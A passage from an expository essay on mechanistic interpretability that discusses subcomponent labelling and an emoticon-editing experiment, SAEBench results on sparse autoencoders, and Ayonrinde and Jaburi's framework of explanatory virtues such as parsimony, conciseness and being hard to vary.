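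Labels can be wrong or unavailable even when the units look readable. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 examples of each. The labels for two query subcomponents missed that these mainly respond just after the start of a text. When the team studied by hand how the network predicts a closing bracket, they could not work out what one attention subcomponent was tracking.

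Readable parts don't guarantee a readable explanation either. For the prediction of "her" after "The princess lost", the team described the main pathways but did not try to understand the full circuit of 150 subcomponents. Understanding how the subcomponents work together is a much larger task than naming them, and intruder detection does not measure that understanding.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including how well an SAE separates different concepts and whether it helps remove specific knowledge from a model. Better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones also work by themselves, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary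 size.

This is strong evidence against choosing an SAE by L0 and reconstruction error alone. It is weaker evidence against description length, because the benchmark doesn't count bits. A code that describes hierarchies in fewer bits might rank Matryoshka SAEs higher than L0 does. Scoring the benchmark's SAEs in bits would show whether description length predicts usefulness better than L0 and reconstruction error do.

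The most direct test so far of whether subcomponents are useful is an edit to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and replaced its output vector with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small corrections to the same matrix using LoRA, an ordinary training method. A correction trained on 10 examples changed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on general text more. A correction trained on 947 examples was better than the manual edit on both measures.

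The manual edit needed no training examples, and its effect followed from the team's interpretation of the subcomponent. But the team picked emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them, so the result is not typical of what people could do with an arbitrary behavior. The team also did not try a comparable edit with transcoder latents.

### Brevity among other virtues

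Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat brevity as one of several explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity:

- **Parsimony** is the number of things an explanation mentions, as in L0.
- **Conciseness** is its description length.
- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that can generate it.

Different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Naming 40 active units from a dictionary of about a million takes 800 bits with fixed-length labels, while naming 50 from a dictionary of 1,024 takes 500, so the first explanation is more parsimonious (fewer units) but the second is more concise (fewer bits). A dictionary of 1,000 directions spaced evenly around a circle takes many bits to list, although a very short program can generate it.

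Ayonrinde and Jaburi give too much credit to the change from L0 to description length when they say it prevents unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled choice of SAE width and makes explanations unique. All three results depend on the error limit or on details of the code.

Apart from simplicity, they consider two virtues especially important for choosing between explanations. One is fruitfulness, or success on data that was not available when someone devised the explanation. The other is being hard to vary, which means that no small change improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

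log(probability of the data given E) − complexity of E.

If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part code length with its sign reversed. Being hard to vary therefore depends on description length, and it has the same difficulty with networks as the two-part code.

They also value co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than separately. Suppose the explanation is that two coins always land the same way up, with heads and tails equally likely. It gives two heads a probability of 1/2, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. The co-explanation is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. Any explanation that predicts every observation with certainty scores zero, so a perfect account of a network gets the same score as a lookup table of its outputs.

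Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that SAEs and circuits both do poorly at unification, the ability to connect different observations. They think compact proofs take more of the virtues into account. They don't give the virtues weights, so researchers can't always use their framework to choose between a shorter explanation and a more fruitful one. But researchers can use it to decide what else to measure when two explanations tie on the frontier. For example, they could repeat the emoticon edit with latents and with subcomponents in the same network, and compare how accurately each explanation lets them predict the effects before they run the edited model.
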